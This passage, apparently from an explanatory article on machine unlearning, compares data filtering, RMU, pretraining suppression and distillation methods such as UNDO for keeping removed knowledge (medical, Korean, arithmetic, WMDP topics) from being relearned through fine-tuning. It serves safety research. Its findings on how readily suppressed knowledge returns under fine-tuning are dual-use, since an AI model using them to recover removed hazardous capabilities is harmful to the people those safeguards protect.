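The document-filtered model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts text. Their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so some of the quick improvement may come from learning the style and vocabulary of research papers rather than medical facts. The experiments also differed in model size and subject.

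RMU did the most damage to the medical answers, but the model needed only 50,000 more tokens to learn them than after filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining did slightly less damage and lasted about 14 times as long as RMU. In smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, and later starts made medical text even harder to learn. At 521 million parameters, however, suppression from the start gave about 85% of the resistance gained by starting 60% of the way through pretraining, and did less damage to general and biology knowledge.

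However, suppression gives up the main advantage of filtering, which is that the model's weights don't depend on the targeted documents, except any the filter missed. Training the suppressed model on some of those documents in reverse made its weights depend on them. It also did worse on medical questions than a model never trained on them. Suppression may suit a developer who wants to slow down misuse, but it would not satisfy someone who asked for a document's influence to be removed.

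### Copying a model into fresh weights

Filtering can't help once a model has been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead tried moving the wanted abilities into a new network. They began with an ideal case, in which a 100-million-parameter model learned English and Korean and a reference model learned only English. They then trained both the bilingual model and a new network with random starting weights to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages, until each almost always agreed with it.

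Both copies now behaved like the reference model, which had never learned Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference, while the new network took about as long. The same happened with multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic. The two copies gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference had to come from what remained in the old weights.

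A new network trained on a teacher's outputs avoids the problem because those outputs are its only link to the old weights, so knowledge that never affects them cannot reach it. In practice there is no ideal reference model to copy, so the teacher has to be an unlearned model, and any knowledge still present in its outputs can pass to the student. Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, and distillation slowed relearning for all of them, as it had in small logic networks. The improvement was smallest for arithmetic after RMU, which had left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

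Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the old model is lost. More damage made the model harder to retrain on the forgotten material, but repairing it took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining would have taken, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

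The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a general language model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell by 4.88%. Other methods achieved similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, on text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. They also set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Shrinking alone destroys no information, so any removal had to happen during the student's short training.
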